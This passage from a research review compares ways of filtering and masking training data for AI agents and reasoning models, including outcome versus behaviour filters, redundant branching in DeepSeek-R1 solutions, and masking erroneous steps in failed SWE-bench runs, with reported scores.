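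They trained the same agent on data that passed each filter and on data that passed both. On their 12 test tasks, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than the original small model, and 100 means it matched the version instruction-tuned by that model's developers.

| Filter | Average score | Tasks with an improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 30.66 | 7 of 12 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 8 of 12 |
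| Both | 53.29 | 9 of 12 |

The difference between the two single filters is too small to rank them on so few tasks. Using both filters seems better, but more than half of the advantage over the behaviour filter alone came from one tool-use benchmark, where the score rose from 46 to 95. Gao and colleagues do not report how many runs were in the two single-filter sets, so differences in set size may also have contributed.

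Outcome filtering also removed most runs on difficult maths tasks, because those runs rarely produced a better model. The researchers think this is why their agent remained weak at improving models on AIME, a mathematics competition.

### Branching in correct reasoning

Correct reasoning can also contain a lot of wasted work. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions to the same roughly 500,000 maths problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained four student models on each set for about the same number of steps. The students reached lower training loss on DeepSeek-R1's solutions but scored lower on five benchmarks than when trained on gpt-oss-120b's, by about 5 points for three students and 21 for the fourth.

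DeepSeek-R1 often started on a new idea without following the previous one very far. Researchers randomly deleted some of the reasoning steps from its solutions and from those of gpt-oss-120b, then retrained the student models. The deletions greatly reduced performance for students trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions, but did little harm with DeepSeek-R1's and even helped on some benchmarks. Many of DeepSeek-R1's steps seem to have been redundant.

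Removing the solutions with the most frequent branching raised the average score by 3.6 points. The student models had imitated this branching, and some followed side branches without reaching an answer. Li and colleagues tested the models on new problems but did not change a misleading cue, so the result is more about inefficient reasoning than shortcuts.

### Useful steps in failed runs

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* tested whether failed runs can be useful demonstrations despite their wrong steps, using 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed runs on artificial bugs. The researchers checked 20 trajectories by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. For the full collection, Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the steps, and the researchers masked those it considered harmful. The table shows the average percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved over repeated evaluations.

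| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| Failed runs | 28.5 |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
| Passing runs | 30.9 |
| Both, nothing masked | 28.5 |
| Both, masked in failed runs only | 32.2 |
| Both, masked in all runs | 29.4 |

Training on failed runs alone produced 90% of the improvement that training on passing runs did. The original model solved very few tasks, so much of what it learned was probably how to search a project, edit files and use its tools, which failed runs also show.

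Adding failed runs to the passing ones lowered the score by 2.4 points, even though it doubled the amount of data. Masking the harmful steps in the failed runs changed this loss to a gain of 1.3 points. The masked and unmasked versions used the same 10,000 runs, so the comparison is good evidence that some of the steps were harmful.

Masking steps in the passing runs as well removed the benefit. Inaccurate labels may be part of the reason. Judged against human labels, Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Claude was also instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path. An agent has to leave that path to repair a mistake, so Claude could easily have flagged useful examples of recovery.

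SCIZOR has a similar weakness. Its formula applies part of a stalled segment's penalty to later steps, so it may remove a successful second grasp along with the failed first one. The benefits of removing stalls evidently outweighed this loss in its benchmarks.

Lauffer and colleagues' experiments show that demonstrations of recovery from errors can be valuable. They trained the 32-billion-parameter student either on 2,000 runs by the expert alone or on a mixture of 961 such runs and 961 in which the expert took over from the student. The student trained on the mixture solved 39.0% of tasks, 4.6 points more than the one trained on expert runs alone, although many runs in the mixture began with the student's errors.

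Those errors helped only as context. With the best mixture, the student solved 40.0% of tasks when the loss excluded its own earlier steps. When the loss included them, it solved 31.8%, barely more than before the training. The smaller student solved 17% either way.
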